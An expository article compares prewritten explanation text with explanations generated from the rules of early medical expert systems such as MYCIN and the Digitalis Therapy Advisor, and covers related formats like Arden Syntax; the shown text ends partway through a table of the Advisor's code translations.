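# Prewritten explanation text versus explanations generated from the rules a program runs

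## Rule-based expert systems and the ways they can explain themselves

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge that its builders collected from specialists. Many of the best-known early ones worked in medicine. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, helped physicians choose drugs against infections, and INTERNIST made diagnoses in internal medicine. Physicians wanted to know the reasons for a program's advice. The builders could write an explanation in advance and store it with the program, or they could have the program compose one from the knowledge it used to reach its advice.

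William Swartout, a computer scientist who took up the problem at MIT in the late 1970s, noticed that people can change a program and forget to update the prewritten text that describes it. He and his colleagues later argued that an explanation should be trusted only if it comes from the same knowledge that drives the program's behaviour.

### Rules, interpreters and traces

A rule is an if-then statement that the program can apply to the facts of a case. The original MYCIN had 200 of them, according to *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter on its design. Each had a premise (the "if" half) and an action (the "then" half). RULE009 is a short one that Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, use as a specimen. Its premise, in the programming language Lisp, looks like this:

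```
($AND (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)
      (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS))
```

CNTXT is a placeholder for whichever organism the program is considering. The first line tests whether the organism's Gram stain, a dye test that divides bacteria into two broad groups, came out negative. The second tests whether the organism is a coccus, meaning that it is round. If both tests succeed, MYCIN carries out the action:

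```
(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)
```

This records that the organism is probably Neisseria, a genus that includes the bacteria that cause gonorrhoea and one form of meningitis. The 800 is a certainty factor, which MYCIN prints in English as .8. It measures how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the premise were definitely true, while TALLY holds the certainty of the premise in the current case. MYCIN could also print the whole rule in English using templates, which are prewritten phrases with blanks that the program fills. Slightly shortened, the printed rule is: if the gram stain of the organism is gramneg and its morphology is coccus, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism is Neisseria.

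The builders kept the knowledge base, which stores the program's rules and facts, separate from the rule interpreter, the code that applies the rules. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the interpreter decides the order in which to try rules, checks whether each rule's premise holds, and carries out the actions of those that pass. MYCIN's interpreter works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looks up the rules that can conclude an identity, including RULE009. Because RULE009 depends on the Gram stain, finding the stain becomes a subgoal. No rule can supply it, so the program asks the physician.

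As it runs, the program also keeps a trace, a record of the steps it took in a case. MYCIN's trace is a tree of goals. Under each goal, the program records the question it asked or the rules it tried, along with whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why. In the sample tree that Scott and colleagues print, RULE009 failed for the organism in question and RULE003 succeeded.

The trace records what the program did for a particular patient, whereas the rules show only what it would do in general. When the user in a sample session asked how MYCIN had established the Gram stain, it printed "You said so", with the number of the question the user had answered. That is a good answer, and the program could not have produced it from the rules alone.

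### Why medical programs needed explanations

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, the program's original author, added a command that displayed the current rule in Lisp, and the group then realised that an English version would be useful to physicians. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own account, credits a 1973 essay by Gorry, of MIT, with making the need for explanations explicit. Gorry's group had a program for acute kidney failure that made good decisions, but he thought it too limited. He wanted a program to give its reasons in terms a physician could understand, so that a specialist could find and correct a wrong step. The same account adds that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice, so they have to understand that advice.

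Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, started from how physicians consult each other. They discuss the case, and the physician seeking advice asks whether the colleague considered some factor or how much a particular finding mattered. Swartout concluded that most physicians would reject a program that only collected data and returned an answer. He also worried about safety, because expert systems cover narrow fields and run on rules of thumb that work in most cases but can go wrong in unusual ones. A physician who can see the program's method has some chance of noticing that a patient lies outside its competence.

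Some survey evidence supports the claim about acceptance. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a consultation program, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions rated highest, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, and never erring in planning treatment scored −0.25. These physicians would apparently tolerate a program that made mistakes more readily than one that couldn't explain its decisions.

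The sample was not neutral, since 85 of the 146 had registered for a course on medical computing and the other 61 were the 41 per cent who replied out of 149 physicians at or near Stanford. The course registrants had more optimistic expectations of computers, but Teach and Shortliffe found no such differences between the groups in what they demanded. A more serious concern is that nearly half the sample had no experience with computers, so the ratings reflect what physicians thought they would want.

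### The Digitalis Therapy Advisor

Swartout's test case was a program for prescribing digitalis, a group of drugs, originally from the foxglove, that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. Digitalis is hard to dose because a toxic dose is only about twice a helpful one, compared with about 20 times for aspirin, according to Swartout's doctoral thesis, *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (1981). He cites studies in which up to 20 per cent of hospital patients on digitalis showed toxic symptoms, and up to 30 per cent of those patients died.

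Pauker, Silverman and Gorry built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor at MIT, and Swartout later revised it and added its first explanations. The physician enters data about the patient, the program recommends a dose, and the physician consults it again once the patient has responded. The program lowers the dose in advance for patients with conditions that make them unusually sensitive to the drug, such as hypercalcemia (too much calcium in the blood).

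The calcium check sets a dose-reduction factor of 0.75 and adds hypercalcemia to the program's list of reasons for a reduction if serum calcium is greater than 10 (presumably milligrams per decilitre, the usual unit) or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously. Otherwise it sets the factor to 1.00, which leaves the dose unchanged, and removes hypercalcemia from the list. The check is a step in a procedure, while RULE009 is a free-standing rule, but both have the same if-then form and raise the same problem of explanation.

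In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows (physicians in specialist training) run the Advisor and ask questions aloud as they thought of them. He answered the questions himself and taped the sessions so that he had transcripts to work from. The participants asked three kinds of question.

Some questions concerned the program's methods. One user asked how it calculated the "body store goal", its target for the amount of drug in the body, because the figure was lower than expected. Others asked for reasons. One user reading the recommendations asked why the program proposed a temporary reduction, and Swartout explained that the patient had surgery coming up and that surgery can increase sensitivity to digitalis even when it is not on the heart. The remaining questions came from confusion about words. When the program asked whether a patient's renal function was stable,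 one user could not tell from the screen that function that was abnormal but steady counted as stable.

Swartout (1983) points out in *XPLAIN* that these questions require very different things of a program. Any program that can translate its own code into English can answer a question about method. To answer a request for reasons, it must also contain the medical knowledge behind the code, which the Advisor lacked. To clear up confusion over a term, it needs a model of how the user's understanding differs from its own, a problem Swartout set aside.

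The trials were informal, and Swartout did no formal analysis and doesn't report how many users or questions there were. The trials are decent evidence that clinicians ask for reasons as well as methods, but they don't show how often clinicians do so.

### Three sources of explanation

Canned text is explanation text that a person writes in advance and the program displays unchanged. An error message is the simplest case, and Swartout's example is a message that the patient is too young for the program to treat. For fuller explanations, the programmer attaches a passage of English to each part of the finished program. When the user asks what is going on, the program displays the passage for the part that is running. For the calcium check, a programmer might write, "High calcium makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, so the program applies a reduction factor of 0.75." The computer treats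 that sentence as a string of characters, so the 0.75 in it is not connected to the 0.75 in the code.

A generated explanation is text that the program composes from its own rules, code or trace. The Advisor's explanation routines read the code of the calcium check and print, among other lines, "I set the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75", taking the number from the code itself. They also use the trace to produce a past-tense report about one patient. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, the report included the user's answer that myxedema was present and the resulting reduction factor of 0.67. The distinction from canned text is not sharp, since a person has to write the templates too, but the text counts as generated because its particulars (which condition, which threshold, which number) come from the material the program runs on. XPLAIN, Swartout's later system,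 also draws on a record of how the advice program was written.

A reconstructive explanation is built after the program has produced its answer, by a separate process with its own knowledge of the field. Such a process might use an account of heart physiology that the dosing program never consults to construct an argument connecting the patient's calcium level to the recommended digitalis dose. The argument need not follow the program's own reasoning. To count as reconstructive, an explanation must draw on separate knowledge, not just come from a separate program. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (1978) describes an Explanation Program distinct from the Consultation Program, but both drew on the same knowledge base, so MYCIN's explanations count as generated.

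### Describing a step and justifying it

A description tells the user what step the program takes, while a justification explains why that step is reasonable. For Swartout, this means reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain", here medicine. The Advisor's English version of the calcium check only describes the step, which is to set the factor to 0.75 if calcium is above 10.

A small region of the heart normally sets its pace. Raised calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over. When several parts set the pace at once, the heart can fall into a dangerous rhythm, so a patient with high calcium should get less digitalis. The Advisor's code doesn't contain this justification, and the program doses correctly without it. Swartout compares the program to a baker who follows a recipe successfully without knowing why it includes baking powder.

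MYCIN's RULE009 doesn't explain why a round, Gram-negative organism is likely to be Neisseria. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's explanations, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that such associations can be justified only by deeper knowledge about disease. One of his examples, which Southwick (1991) repeats in *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the field, is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under seven. A reader who has only the rule might guess that the reason is poisoning or allergy, but it is that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth.

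A program can answer "why?" by describing what it is doing without explaining the medical reason for it. When the Advisor asked for the serum calcium level, the user could type "why?" and the program would print its chain of goals: it was trying to begin therapy, which required checking sensitivities, and it was now checking the one due to calcium. This showed the user where the program was in its work, but it would not help a student who wanted to know what calcium has to do with digitalis.

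Supporters of canned, generated and reconstructive explanation disagree about several questions that evidence could in principle settle. One is how quickly drift builds up and whether readers notice it. Drift is the growing mismatch between a program and its explanation when people edit the two separately. They also disagree about whether composing text from the program's own rules guarantees fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches what the program knows and does (machine-learning researchers usually say faithfulness). Other disputes are whether generated text can justify the program's steps or only list them, and whether an explanation has to follow the program's actual route when a different argument would be clearer to the reader. All of these disputes arose over programs whose rules a person had written. Whether the answers are the same for a program that learned its behaviour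 from data is also disputed.

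## The case for explanations written in advance

Prewritten explanations are easy to implement. To print an error message when a patient is too young, the programmer only has to add a test for age and write the message. For a working step such as the Advisor's calcium check, the programmer can store the text under the procedure's name, and the program looks it up when the physician asks. The lookup takes a few lines of code and returns the text whether or not it is correct.

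### Text fields in commercial shells

Many developers bought a shell instead of building an expert system from scratch. A shell is an expert system without the knowledge. It supplies the rule interpreter and the user interface, and the developer adds rules for a particular field. Some shells also let the developer add explanation text.

KnowledgeWorks, a commercial shell for the programming language Lisp, is one example. In LispWorks' *KnowledgeWorks and Prolog User Guide*, the developer gives a rule three pieces of text. The one under `:why` explains why the rule may fire (carry out its action), the one under `:what` explains what it does, and the one under `:because` gives the ultimate reason for it. The manual's example is a rule that schedules deliveries, and its final clause is:

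```
:because ("A customer requires ~S to be moved to ~S" ?l ?d)
```

Each `~S` is a blank that the program fills with the load (`?l`) or the destination (`?d`) in the current case. The code in LispWorks' *Explanation Facility*, an appendix to the manual, keeps these texts in a table separate from the rules. The program looks up a rule's name in the table, fills in the blanks and adds the result to the explanation. If the table has no entry for that rule, the program adds nothing. Strictly speaking, the text is a template, but the reason it gives, that a customer wants the load moved, is the same in every case.

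The business-software company SAP has a comparable feature in its environment, health and safety product. Rule developers add extra syntax to control what an explanation includes and how detailed it is, which SAP notes keeps irrelevant interim results off the screen. They can also insert a stored phrase by typing its key as `[#phrase key#]`. SAP suggests using these phrases for comments, such as the background to a law.

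### The explanation slot in Arden Syntax

Arden Syntax is a standard format for medical decision rules, meant to let one hospital use rules that another has written. It grew out of a 1989 retreat on sharing medical knowledge bases. Health Level Seven International (HL7), a standards body for health data, publishes it. Each file, called a medical logic module, contains enough logic for a single decision, such as whether to warn a doctor that a patient should not have a certain drug.

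A module consists of labelled fields called slots. In the text of version 3.0, HL7 (2023) puts the slots that the computer runs in a "knowledge" category. They cover the data to fetch, the event that sets the module off, the condition to test and the action to take. A separate "library" category holds text for people:

```
library:
  purpose:     ... ;;
  explanation: This woman has a positive hepatitis B surface antigen titer ... ;;
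  keywords:    ... ;;
  citations:   ... ;;
  links:       ... ;;
```

HL7's example module on hepatitis B in pregnancy includes a prewritten explanation, which states that the woman tested positive within the past year and that her newborn is therefore at risk. A hospital's system can show this text when a clinician asks why the module reached its decision. The text seems to describe a particular patient, but it is the same for everyone, and it is true of her only if the module raises its warning solely for women with that test result.

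Every module must have an explanation slot, but the author may leave it empty. The slot accepts any text except two semicolons in a row, which mark its end, so the format doesn't require the explanation to match the logic.

The standard is still in use and under revision. HL7 reaffirmed version 2.10 as a full ("normative") standard in August 2024, according to HL7's *Arden Syntax*, a list of its release notices. Version 3.0, which adds a way to fetch data through HL7's newer FHIR standard for health records, is out for trial use. Its third trial edition appeared on 1 July 2026 (Laakso, 2026, *STU Publication of Health Level Seven Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems*). The 2023 text of version 3.0 describes the explanation slot in the same words as HL7 (2014), a draft of version 2.10. The standard therefore still uses free text for explanations, but this doesn't show that hospitals fill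 in the slot or that clinicians read it.

### Cost

Canned text is easy to add because the developer doesn't have to change how the program reasons. Even Swartout, who argued against it, agreed that it was a relatively easy way to provide explanations in a small program. He found that generating explanations from code took more work, because the developer had to choose variable names that would mean something to a physician and structure the program so that a specialist could follow it.

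The more ambitious methods take even more work. Explainable Expert Systems, a later framework from Swartout's group, requires developers to write a more abstract account of their field, from which the system compiles the rules. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues reported in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998) that developers had been slow to adopt such frameworks. They suggested that the extra work looked onerous to developers who mainly wanted the program to reason correctly.

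Dobbs and Saunders (1990), in *Explanation Generation in Expert Systems*, report Wick and Slagle's observation that many expert systems in working use needed an explanation facility, but their owners could not afford the major redesign that the sophisticated methods required. Dobbs and Saunders were adding explanations to an existing shell, which stored its knowledge in frames (records that describe an object through a set of slots). They gave the rules descriptive, English-like names that the program could print without translation, and they recorded the order in which the rules fired, so canned text was not the only cheap option. For deeper background about an object, however, they proposed adding a description as another slot on its frame.

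These are the judgements of people who built these programs, and none of them compared the hours each method took. But they all agree that prewritten text is easier, and it is hard to see how writing a sentence beside a rule could take more work than redesigning the program around its explanations.

A method that takes little work is also attractive if users seldom ask for explanations. Amzi!'s *Explanation*, a chapter of a tutorial on building expert systems, says developers probably overestimate how much the feature matters to users, who typically just want the answer. This is one vendor's opinion, and it seems to conflict with Teach and Shortliffe's survey, in which physicians rated the ability to explain above every other demand. Both could be right, since a physician may want to be able to ask and still rarely do so. In that case, a developer has good reason to provide explanations but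 not to put much work into them.

### Wording for the reader

A person who writes explanations for physicians can leave out details they don't need. The Advisor's generated report about the patient with myxedema included such details. After the user's answer, the report listed four operations, and three of them only moved myxedema on or off the program's internal lists, for example by removing it from the "degradable conditions". Swartout called these steps "somewhat mystifying". The program needed them to keep track of why it had reduced the dose, but they had little to do with medicine. The report gave the new "factor of reduction" as 0.67 but never stated plainly that the program was going to lower the dose.

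A specialist could have written, "This patient has an underactive thyroid, which increases sensitivity to digitalis, so the program reduces the dose by about a third." This is shorter than the generated explanation and contains more of what the physician wants to know. The comparison is a little unfair to generated text, because a better generator could also have left out the record-keeping. But a specialist can write this sentence without anyone having to build that generator.

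A writer can also prepare text at more than one level of detail. Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* describes this in JEMAH, a system that translated English into Malay by applying grammar rules. The rules had names such as PCL-NP, so Tong added files of canned text with a record for each rule. Each record listed the rule's name, its author, the date of last modification, a marker of its importance and intended readers, and some keywords. It then described the rule in a short abstract and a fuller text.

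When a user asked how JEMAH had translated a word, the program took the sequence of rules from its trace and printed a description of each in that order, using text a person had written in advance. Combining canned text with a trace in this way can give the user a readable account of what happened in the particular case.

The wording still depends on the writer. A linguist could probably understand JEMAH's description of PCL-NP, "absorbs a following NP into a PARTCL", but many translators could not. Tong had named translators as one of the three groups the explanations were for.

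Prewritten text is also easy to translate, because a human translator can work on it directly. The 2014 Arden draft from HL7 includes a penicillin-allergy warning in English and German, stored under the same key. The program chooses between them according to the user's language setting. SAP also shows its stored phrases in the user's logon language.

### Reasons that the rules leave out

Like the Advisor, a car-advice program described by Amzi! works without containing the reasons for its steps. When the user reports that the car won't start, the engine turns over and there is a smell of gas, the program recommends waiting five minutes and trying again. If the user asks why, it prints the rule it used, which mostly repeats what the user has just typed. The rule records a mechanic's habit but omits the reason for it, which a mechanic could give in one sentence: the smell suggests that too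 much fuel has reached the engine, and some of it will evaporate in five minutes.

Swartout acknowledged that methods for translating code into English typically cannot justify the code "without resorting to canned-text explanations". He didn't consider canned text a good solution, because people can change the text and the code independently and a programmer has to anticipate every question. XPLAIN was his attempt to get justifications from another source. But a developer with an ordinary rule-based program, and no system like XPLAIN to rewrite it, could add the reasons only by writing them down.

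The best time to write explanations down is at the start. In *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, Fennel and Johannes urged developers to collect "IF, THEN, BECAUSE" rules instead of plain if-then ones. They cited a suggestion that the first interviews with a specialist yield better material for explanations than for problem-solving. If developers ignore that material, it tends to disappear. Fennel and Johannes compared this loss to the way compiling a conventional program strips out the programmer's comments. The finished knowledge base may omit the goals behind a rule, its intended use and the budget limits of the time, so the true explanation may no longer be available when someone later questions the rule.

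Their own design therefore stored a good deal of text with each rule. One field restated the rule in English, and others recorded who originated it, when it was last updated, and which cases or tests it came from. For the program's higher-level goals, they recommended simple English statements in many cases. They chose English there because it suited the material, since the same design used diagrams and links to further reading elsewhere.

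Free text can also carry sources and warnings. In Arden Syntax, an author can list medical papers in the citations slot and mark each one as supporting or refuting the module's logic. A physician who doubts the advice can then check the evidence for and against it. The logic runs the same without this text, so a program that translated only the logic could not reproduce that text.

Providing a field for an explanation doesn't guarantee that anyone will write a reason in it. Even HL7's own example gives the mother's positive test as the reason her newborn is at risk but omits that a mother can pass the virus to her child at birth, which most doctors would know. The omission is partly due to how HL7 defines the slots. The explanation slot describes how the module works, and a separate purpose slot describes why the hospital is using it. A clinician who asks why the module reached its decision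 may therefore get a description of the step when a justification would be more useful, although the module's author is free to include both.

### How common the practice was

According to Tong, by 1990 almost all commercial shells could use a trace to explain why they were asking a question or how they had reached a conclusion. To explain the rules themselves, most had only canned text attached to rules and variables. The typical shell therefore used a trace to explain the particular case and text written by a person to explain the rule. Tong wrote this in a brief review of earlier work and gave no count of shells, so it is best read as an informed impression of the market.

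Eight years later, Barzilay and colleagues found little sign that generated explanations had become ordinary practice. Their example was a popular textbook by Giarratano and Riley, based on the widely used CLIPS shell. Its introduction stresses the importance of explanation twice, but the remaining 600 pages never mention it. One textbook can't establish how developers behaved, and this one omits canned text as well as generated explanations. But it does suggest that many people learned to build expert systems without learning how to add explanations. For those developers, the realistic alternative to a few written sentences was probably no explanation at all.

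### Where prewritten text works best

Prewritten text is safest in a small program. One person could reread 200 explanations, one for each rule in the original MYCIN, in a day or two. The writer also has to anticipate users' questions, which Swartout thought was nearly impossible to do fully for a large system. It is much easier for a module that makes a single decision, because the clinician's main question will be why its warning appeared.

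It also helps if the rules rarely change, since the text may fall behind with each edit. One person should be responsible for both the rule and its text, but that can be hard to arrange. Barzilay and colleagues thought it difficult for the same person to be an expert both in the field and in communicating it. If a specialist writes the rules and someone else writes the explanations, the specialist has to tell the writer about every change.

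Whenever someone changes a rule, someone needs to reread its explanation before the new version goes into use. Arden Syntax provides some of the record-keeping this requires. HL7 requires each module to carry a version number, the date of its last revision and a validation status, which is "testing" for a new module and "expired" for one that is out of date. Each module also has a field for the specialist responsible for validating and installing it. When a hospital borrows a module, that field should be blank, and the status should not be "production", which means approved for clinical use. The borrowing hospital has to name its own specialist, accept responsibility and set the status. This gives the specialist an obvious occasion to compare the explanation with the logic.

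However, the single date covers the whole module. If a hospital changed a threshold last week, the module will have a recent date, even though nobody may have read its explanation for ten years. A second date, for the last review of the text, would let a program list every explanation that has not been reviewed since its rule changed. This would catch missed reviews, though not careless ones.

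## The case for generating explanations from the rules the program runs

Review dates only help if someone meets them and rereads the text carefully. Swartout wanted to make this rereading unnecessary by having the program compose its explanation from the code it runs, so that editing the code also changes the explanation.

The idea grew out of a complaint about software manuals. Swartout (1977), in *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations*, observed that programmers tend to write documentation as an afterthought and must remember to update it whenever they change the system. The manual may also be in another room when the user needs it. He proposed that the Advisor describe itself on request, using its own code.

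### Swartout's objections to canned text

By 1981 the complaint about manuals had become an objection to canned text. Swartout concluded that because people can change the text and the code independently, it is difficult to "guarantee" that a program's explanations agree with its behaviour. When he restated the objection in 1983, he wrote "maintain" instead. He may have meant nothing by the change, but the two words support different arguments. The guarantee is missing as soon as a programmer stores the text, even if nobody ever edits the program. The difficulty of maintaining consistency depends on how often people edit the program and how careful they are, so it could be a serious problem in one hospital and a trivial one in another.

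Prewritten explanations take little work to write at first, but anyone who later edits the program must also update the text. This step is easy to skip because an outdated explanation doesn't change the program's advice.

Swartout also objected that prewritten text requires the programmer to foresee every question. The 1977 Advisor could answer eight kinds. A physician could ask how a procedure works, how the program sets a variable, or how it uses one, either in general or in the current session. The other two kinds concerned why the program calls a procedure. These questions apply to every procedure or variable in the program, so a writer would need a separate passage for each combination. The passages about the current session couldn't be finished in advance because they depend on the patient's figures.

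Generating explanations from rules reduces how much developers must anticipate, but they still have to foresee the types of question users will ask. Scott and colleagues tried to anticipate every type of question users might ask MYCIN, and they built a routine, which they called a specialist, for each type. One of their sample questions is how MYCIN uses the site of a culture to decide an organism's identity. The same specialist could answer that question about any other pair of properties, including a newly added pair. But MYCIN could not answer a type of question that the developers had not foreseen. For example, it could not tell a user whether two organisms had the same identity, so the user had to ask for each identity and compare them.

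Swartout also objected that a program has no model of what its canned text means, so it can't point out that two explanations are analogous or choose a more abstract one for a reader who wants less detail. The early generators didn't meet this demanding standard either. The original Advisor translated its code line by line and couldn't suggest analogies, although XPLAIN could.

*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) describes a later program, the Program Enhancement Advisor, which recommends improvements to Lisp programs. To persuade a user to replace the command SETQ with SETF, the Advisor searches its knowledge base for differences between the two and picks the one that affects ease of maintenance: SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, while SETF can assign one to any "generalized variable". According to its record of the user, this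 term is unfamiliar, so the Advisor adds a definition.

The program also keeps a plan of the explanation, which records the purpose of each clause and the other strategies the program could have used. If the user doesn't understand, the program can consult the plan and try a different strategy. A writer could prepare several versions of a prewritten passage, as Tong did for JEMAH, but would have to guess which part of the first version would confuse people.

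### The fidelity requirement

Moore and Paris worked on Explainable Expert Systems, the framework from Swartout's group. Their paper lists nine requirements for an explanation facility, and the first is fidelity. They hold that people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, so the facility must compose its text directly from the knowledge the system uses to solve problems. They rule out canned text because, as the system evolves, it is "impossible to ensure" that text written earlier still describes the system's behaviour.

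They rule out templates for the same reason, since the words around the blanks can go out of date just as a whole canned sentence can. For example, the template for the KnowledgeWorks delivery rule gives a customer's request as the reason for every move. Suppose a developer extends the rule so that it also moves stock between the company's own depots. The program will still fill in the load and the destination correctly, but its explanation of a depot transfer will cite a customer's request when there is no customer.

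Taken literally, this ban would also cover MYCIN, which uses templates to produce its English. But MYCIN's templates describe the language in which the rules are written and contain no medical claims, so they stay true when a specialist adds or changes a rule. A template that makes a claim about one particular rule, such as that a customer wants the load moved, can become false when that rule changes. The literal reading is probably too strict anyway, because every generator needs some prewritten material to turn symbols into sentences, and even Moore and Paris's own system uses explanation strategies that people wrote in advance. A more workable requirement is that everything an explanation states about the program's knowledge should come from that knowledge.

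### The argument in premises

Swartout and his colleagues never set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it can take this form:

1. People store canned text separately from the code it describes, and they can change either one without the other.
2. People go on editing expert systems after the explanations are in place.
3. The program can't detect a mismatch, because it treats the text as a string of characters.
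4. Therefore, nothing guarantees that a canned explanation matches the program.
5. Readers should trust an explanation only if something guarantees that it matches the program.
6. Composing the text from the knowledge that the program runs on provides this guarantee, and no other method does.
7. Therefore, readers should trust only generated explanations.

The argument has a weak conclusion, that text kept separately from the program carries no guarantee, and a strong one, that only generated text deserves trust. The weak conclusion is hard to dispute because it follows from how people store and edit the text. But it would hold even if every prewritten explanation in use today were correct, so a physician learns little from it. Most of what physicians read, including textbooks, also lacks such a guarantee. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to check an explanation, but it is not evidence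 that the explanation is wrong.

The strong conclusion depends on the premise that trust requires a guarantee of accuracy. Moore and Paris move quickly from requiring that an explanation be accurate to requiring a method that ensures accuracy. An explanation can be accurate without such a method. If a specialist confirmed this morning that a canned sentence matched the code, and neither has changed since, the sentence is accurate and a physician has good reason to believe it.

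Requiring a guarantee that explanations match the program still has some merit. In Swartout's account, a user asks for an explanation when the program's advice looks suspicious, so the explanation serves as a check on the advice. An explanation that may have stopped matching the program at some unknown time is a weak check, because a physician at a terminal can't tell outdated text from current text. This argument is most persuasive for a large program that many people edit, especially one that doses a drug as dangerous as digitalis, and much less so for a hospital module that makes a single decision and has a named specialist who rereads the text after every edit. The strong conclusion also depends on trust being all or nothing, when in fact it comes in degrees.

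The claim that only generation guarantees consistency is also open to question. Swartout wrote in both 1981 and 1983 that consistency "is assured" when explanations reflect the code directly, but this assumes that the routines that turn code into English are correct. A hospital using prewritten text could also refuse to install an edited rule until someone has approved its explanation. The reviewer might still miss an error, but the hospital would not be relying on the writer alone.

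Swartout's own early program mixed generated and canned text, contrary to the strong conclusion. In one 1977 session, the Advisor asked whether the rhythm of the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, had become regular, and the user typed "why?". The program translated its current goals into English, then added a canned passage saying that a regular rhythm in a patient with atrial fibrillation can point to digitalis toxicity. The programmer had supplied that passage because the code didn't contain the information. Swartout later credited Kastner, Weiss and Kulikowski with producing good explanations from a similar mixture in a program that selected therapies. A reader who accepted the strong conclusion would have to distrust the canned part of such an answer, which in the 1977 session contained the medical reason for the question.

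### How MYCIN turns a rule into English

MYCIN's rules use a small vocabulary. Scott and colleagues report that the builders composed every rule from a library of 60 primitives, which are the basic operations of the rule language. RULE009, the rule that identifies Neisseria, uses three of them: `$AND`, `SAME` and `CONCLUDE`. Each primitive has a template that lists its arguments in order, and the program uses it to work out what each symbol in a rule stands for. The template for `CONCLUDE` is `(CNTXT PARM VALU TALLY CF)`, and the action of RULE009 fits it as follows:

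| Place in the template | Symbol in RULE009 | What it stands for | Words in the printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNTXT | CNTXT | the object under consideration | "the organism" |
| PARM | IDENTITY | the property that the rule settles | "the identity" |
| VALU | NEISSERIA | the value it concludes | "Neisseria" |
| TALLY | TALLY | the certainty of the premise in this case | none |
| CF | 800 | the certainty factor | "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" |

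To print the action, the program translates each argument and puts the results into the blanks of an English phrase. It translates the two uses of `SAME` in the premise the same way, producing the conditions about Gram stain and shape, so nobody had to write a sentence about Neisseria.

If a specialist decided that the evidence was much weaker and changed the 800 to 200, the printed rule would change at once. MYCIN describes a certainty of .2 as "weakly suggestive evidence", so the number and the adverb would both be right. With canned text, someone would have to find the sentence and correct it.

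The templates also help MYCIN find rules. Suppose a user asks how the program decides that an organism might be Neisseria. The specialist for that type of question starts with a stored list of rules that can settle an organism's identity. It checks the rules' actions, not their premises, because only actions draw conclusions. It then keeps the rules that have NEISSERIA in the VALU place and prints them in English, so the answer would include a matching rule added just the day before.

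Scott and colleagues compared this design with one that stores a description of every rule, in whatever form the explanation program needs. If the program has many rules built from a few primitives, describing the primitives takes less storage. More importantly, a new rule built from existing primitives needs no new description. Describing each of the original MYCIN's 200 rules would have taken 200 entries, compared with 60 for the primitives. If the number of rules doubled, describing every rule would take 400 entries, while describing the primitives would still take 60.

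These figures slightly overstate the generator's advantage, because the program also needs an English phrase for each property that a rule can mention, such as the shape of an organism. This vocabulary grows as the program takes on new areas of medicine, but it should grow more slowly than the rules because many rules share the same properties. The difference is greatest for edits, since a specialist who changes a rule's threshold, value or certainty factor has no text to update, however many rules there are. The comparison assumes that new rules use the existing primitives, which Scott and colleagues state as a condition.

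### How MYCIN answers a question about a case

MYCIN explains what it did for a particular patient using its trace, which Scott and colleagues call the history tree. In their sample session, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program finds the current goal in the tree, moves up to the goal above it and identifies the rule that connects them. Here that rule is RULE037, which uses where the patient caught the infection to determine the organism's category.

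MYCIN rewords RULE037 for the user instead of printing it as it stands. It first restates the user's question in full to show how it has interpreted the single word WHY. It then separates the rule's conditions into those it has already established and those it hasn't. It has established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), but not whether the infection came from the hospital. If it didn't, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria.

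The user can type WHY again to move up another level, and the program explains that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity. The user can also move down by asking HOW the program established one of the conditions. When the user asks about oxygen, MYCIN reports that RULE027 gave evidence of .8 that the organism was facultative and .2 that it was anaerobic.

The same record lets MYCIN explain why it did not reach a conclusion. A specialist finds the rules that could have led to that conclusion and looks up in the tree why each one failed. A canned passage about Neisseria could list the conditions that the organism has to meet, but it could not show the physician which ones this organism had failed to meet.

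Generation works only on knowledge in a form that the explanation routines can read. MYCIN's routines were built to read rules, but the part of the program that chose drugs was originally ordinary Lisp code. According to *Explanation as a Topic*, this is why Clancey became interested in converting that code into rules. The routines didn't read the code of the rule interpreter either. Programmers built their own understanding of the interpreter into the specialists, so an edit to the interpreter could leave a specialist's account of how MYCIN used the medical rules out of date, though it wouldn't affect the translation of the rules themselves.

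### How the Digitalis Advisor describes its code

Swartout wrote his version of the Advisor in OWL, an experimental programming language based on English. Because its procedures and variables had recognisable medical names, the explanation routines could go through a procedure piece by piece and replace each piece with a stock phrase. Swartout prints the code for the calcium check beside the English that the program made from it. These are the main pieces, slightly simplified:

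| Code | English |
|---|---|
| `CHECK (SENSITIVITY (DUE (TO CALCIUM)))` | "to check sensitivity due to calcium I do the following steps" |
| `OR`, around the whole procedure | "I do one of the following" |
| `GREATER-THAN 10 (QUANTA SERUM-CALCIUM)` | "the level of serum calcium is greater than 10" |
| `IV-STATUS CALCIUM GIVEN` | "intravenous calcium is given" |
| `BECOME (FACTOR REDUCTION-HYPERCALCEMIA 0.75)` | "I set the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75" |
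| `BECOME-ALSO (REASONS REDUCTION HYPERCALCEMIA)` | "I add hypercalcemia to the reasons of reduction" |

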